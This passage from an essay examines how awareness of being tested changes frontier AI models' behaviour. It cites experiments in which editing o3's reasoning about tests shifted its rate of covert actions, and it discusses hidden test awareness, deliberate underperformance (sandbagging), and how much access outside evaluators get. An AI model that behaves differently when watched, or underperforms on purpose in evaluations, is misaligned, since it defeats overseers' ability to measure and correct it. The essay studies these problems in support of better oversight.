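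There is still good evidence that awareness of being tested can change behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The experiment measured misconduct, not ability, but it is stronger evidence than a count of samples that show awareness because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

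Counting what a model writes can also miss awareness of being tested that it never puts into words. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model mentioned it. Using internal readings, Anthropic judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of which way those choices changed, or by how much. Readers need both the direction and the size of the change to correct a test result for awareness.

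### The access that helps

The o3 experiment was possible only because the researchers could read and edit the model's reasoning. A tester who sees only answers can't tell a model that doesn't know the chemistry from one that knows it and submits the wrong answer. Apollo and METR have had reasoning records for tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, but these records become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

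Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to be allowed to train the model further, see the signals inside it as it works, and test versions with fewer safeguards, like those CAISI used to test American models. It also wants them to have any method the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests. Apollo has an interest here, since its work depends on access, but the UK AISI contest supports its case for further training. The contest gives less support to relying on internal signals, which correctly identified one sandbagging model but also produced false positives, and the testers did not trust them enough to use them much.

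None of this would reveal a stronger model that the developer never submitted. The developer's staff would be more likely to know about one, and could also explain which training methods or tools the company left out of the test. METR made a small start on this by interviewing an Anthropic employee about Mythos 5.1. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly because tests of the final version come too late to catch dangers that arise during development.

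Employees who speak to an evaluator still depend on the company for their jobs. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions from superiors and told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Regulators already had the road measurements, but the employee could explain them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities, but not employees who take the same information to a competitor.

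Even evaluators on good terms with a developer may get little access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Access can also end from one model to the next. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the model's release was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

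A competitor or a hostile government will usually get much less access. Reasoning records could help a competitor train its own model, and staff interviews could reveal research plans. A hostile government would most want the version of the model without safeguards. Even an honest developer has these reasons to refuse, so a refusal is only weak evidence that it is hiding capability.

Open-weight models are the main exception, since a tester can download a copy, train it further, examine its internal signals and remove its safeguards without asking anyone. For closed models, an evaluator that both sides accept could publish its findings along with a list of the access it received. The rival can also measure the product that customers use, as the engineers in West Virginia did. If an ordinary account outperforms the version in the official test under the same harness and budget, the developer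 needs to explain the difference. This check can't be used on a model that the company uses only internally.
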